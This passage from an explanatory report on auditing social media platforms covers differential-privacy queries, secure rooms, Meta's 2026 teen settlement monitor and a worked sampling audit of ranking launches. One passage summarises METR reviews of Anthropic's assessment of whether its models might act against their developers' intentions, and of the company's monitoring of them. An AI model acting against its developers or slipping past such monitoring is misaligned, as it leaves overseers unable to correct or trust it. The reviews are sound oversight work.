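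Outside auditors of advertising often have to guess at characteristics that platforms do not report, for example by building audiences from public voter records. This adds errors, and the method can seldom be reused for a different question. In an earlier study of job advertisements, Imana and colleagues needed to know the proportion of men and women among several employers' staff, which would not help an audit of housing advertisements. With platform support, an auditor could use the same procedure to study many different questions.

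The noise has to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an answer can reveal about any one person. In its standard form, for any two lists of data D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible answers S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is the noisy procedure, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, changing one person's data can make any answer at most about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely. An auditor who sees the answer therefore learns little about whether that person's score was high or low.

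The protection weakens as an auditor asks more questions about the same people, because in the simplest guarantee the values of ε add up. Ten questions at 0.5 each give a total of 5, and e^5 is about 148, which is very weak protection. Auditors would need a fixed privacy budget, carefully chosen questions and larger samples.

This is a good answer to the objection that audits must expose either users or trade secrets. But the auditor still has to trust that the platform scores audit queries with the same model it uses for real feeds. An inspector inside the company could test this by taking a random sample of scores logged for real users and having the audit system score the same content using the same stored data. Apart from the noise, the two distributions should match.

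The method also covers only one part of a recommender system. It could show that the video app gives sad videos higher scores for teenagers than for adults, but not whether filters later remove those videos or how one video leads to another over an evening. Imana and colleagues describe a design, and using it would require a platform's cooperation.

### Secure rooms and the right to mention a redaction

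Some evidence, including ranking weights, staff messages and individual viewing histories, is too sensitive to leave the company even with noise added. Auditors can read these files in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection. They can run analyses there, but somebody checks their notes before they leave. A regulator or court should appoint that person, because a company employee could use the check to censor the notes.

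Secure rooms are slow and expensive, and few people can use them. The company may also leave out an important file. Readers of the final report must rely on the auditor's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

Two reviews of the AI developer Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, show how the terms of access affect what readers learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's own assessment of the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers read the internal version of the report but had no other inside evidence. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

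They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but did not change their overall verdict. Weaker monitoring would matter for a more capable model, just as Platform B's reliance on a single filter would matter if the filter failed.

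METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

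Social media auditors could adopt the same rule. Stating that "one finding depends on redacted experiment results" reveals no trade secret, and it helps readers and regulators see where to press for more information.

A confidential audit does not let outsiders check the finding. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards for AI while relying on opaque judgement, partly because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others could test. The same problem affects platforms. Ten confidential audits might improve ten products, but the next auditor would not learn from them what a good prevalence measurement looks like. Auditors could publish their methods and error rates even if they have to keep the ranking weights secret.

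### The monitor in Meta's settlement

An independent monitor differs from an ordinary auditor mainly because it stays for years, so it can see whether a company keeps its promises. Meta's August 2026 settlement, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing, creates such a monitor. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, and Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that roughly $5 billion of this depends on its competitors accepting similar obligations.

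The settlement calls the monitor an independent auditor. Meta and a State Committee, a bipartisan group of up to six attorney general offices, must both approve the choice. The access clause, quoted by the US digital rights group EFF (2026), covers staff, systems, raw data and "internal documents and communications". The material must be unprivileged and "reasonably relevant and sufficient" for judging whether Meta has carried out the settlement's terms on its products.

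This access is broad, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) calls it "expansive", but it excludes much of what such a monitor could usefully examine. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* points out that the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed largely untouched. Meta has to offer teenagers a chronological feed and remind them of it four times a year. An auditor could therefore check whether that option works, but might have no right to ask why staff rejected a safer ranking. Excluding privileged records could also lead to disputes like the one over the July 2023 chat.

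The settlement's reporting and research duties serve different people:

| Duty | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|
| The auditor reports its findings and can raise concerns | The State Committee, on behalf of the participating states |
| Summaries of the findings, without confidential material | The public |
| Meta shares data from users who consent | An independent research foundation and the researchers who work with it |
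| Meta reports a teenager's screen time and contacts | Parents who have linked their account to the teenager's |

Journalists and academics outside the foundation get no right to the auditor's evidence. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that the settlement gives private parties no new right to enforce it. The participating governments and the courts have that power.

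Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification is important but that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the actual data. *This week's Meta settlement will reverberate across the world for years* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar shares the concern about the auditor provisions. The research foundation may help, though Platformer notes that nobody yet knows how much freedom the foundation's researchers will have. Because the foundation relies on consent, its data could also have the self-selection problem that affects browser extensions.

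The auditor's power is limited too. If it identifies a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Meta (2026) states that the auditor will review its compliance annually for five years, whereas most of the terms last ten. For the last five years, the states will have to find problems another way.

Some details are stronger than anything in the first DSA audits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that the auditor must set or approve the methods and metrics for judging compliance, so Meta cannot choose them alone. Within a year, any commercial age check that Meta uses may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17, for adults. EY had no such numerical limit when it judged YouTube's age-estimation model. The percentages exclude teenagers who deliberately trick the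 check, so the real share with adult accounts could be higher.

Meta must also regularly measure how often teenagers see harmful or age-inappropriate content and give the auditor data on this, which reduces its incentive to avoid looking for such content. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, an AI-assisted analysis in a trade publication, the company must also document its reasons when it declines to adopt an industry development, a limited version of the duty to record rejected mitigations. ComplexDiscovery warns that school districts and other plaintiffs might obtain these records in their own lawsuits, which gives Meta a reason to word them cautiously.

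EFF objects that the settlement requires Meta to collect and analyse more information about teenagers for a decade, and does not stop the attorneys general from seeking that information for law enforcement. The objection is strongest against age checks and the matching of secondary accounts, which have to single out individuals. Measuring exposure is less intrusive because staff can label a random sample of views with names removed, and the auditor can check the calculation inside Meta's systems and take away only the totals.

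### A worked audit of 40 launches

Suppose that the video app's own rules require staff to measure harmful views before launching any ranking change. An independent auditor wants to know how often they skip this step, and proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor uses the deployment log to list every ranking change that reached more than 1% of users during the year. The list includes experiments that never officially ended, since a company could otherwise avoid the audit by calling a launch a test. It contains 2,000 changes.
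2. The company stops deleting records. Only then does the auditor draw 40 changes at random, so that staff cannot tidy the files in advance.
3. For each change, the auditor asks for the intake form, the risk screening, the experiment results, the decision with the alternatives considered, and the checks after launch.
4. The auditor interviews staff about any gaps or contradictions and compares the files with the underlying data.

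Fully examining 40 launches at 30 hours each would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months for one person. A large platform could manage that, but examining all 2,000 changes this way would take 50 times as long.

Suppose the auditor finds that staff measured harmful views before 30 of the launches and skipped the measurement before four. For the other six, the relevant records are missing. The estimated failure rate depends on how the auditor counts those six:

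| Treatment of the six missing files | Launches without the required measurement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 34 (12%) | 5% to 27% |
| Assume staff measured harm in all six | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4% to 23% |
| Assume staff measured harm in none | 10 of 40 (25%) | 14% to 40% |

Leaving out the missing files could make the estimate too low, because a team that skipped the measurement may also be more likely to have lost the file. The auditor should publish the second and third rows together. Staff skipped the measurement in between 4% and 40% of the 2,000 launches, or 80 to 800 launches, allowing for both the missing files and sampling error. The auditor should also report the six missing files, which are 15% of the sample, as a separate failure of record keeping.

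The reasons for the gaps also matter. Suppose the company withheld three of the files as privileged, deleted two when an employee left, and never created the sixth. The auditor could ask for the experiment data behind the three privileged files without the lawyers' comments. If the data showed that staff had measured harm in two cases but not in the third, the number of failures among the 40 would be between 5 and 8, instead of between 4 and 10.

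The 30 complete files would show that staff looked for harm and who accepted the result, but not whether the measurements were correct. The auditor could test that by asking experts to relabel a sample of views from a few of the experiments.

Even if all 40 files were complete and showed the required measurement, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that staff had skipped the measurement in fewer than about 7% of launches. Staff could still have skipped it in up to about 140 launches.

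A random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. If five of the 2,000 launches did serious damage, each would have a 2% chance of selection, and the audit would include at least one only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98^5). The auditor could instead draw 20 launches from the 100 that most affected teenagers' feeds and 20 from the other 1,900. If all five harmful launches were among the 100, the chance of including at least one would rise to about 68%.

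To estimate the failure rate for the whole year, the auditor would then have to weight each sampled launch by the number of launches it represents, which is 5 in the first group and 95 in the second. One failure in the second group would therefore raise the estimate 19 times as much as one in the first.
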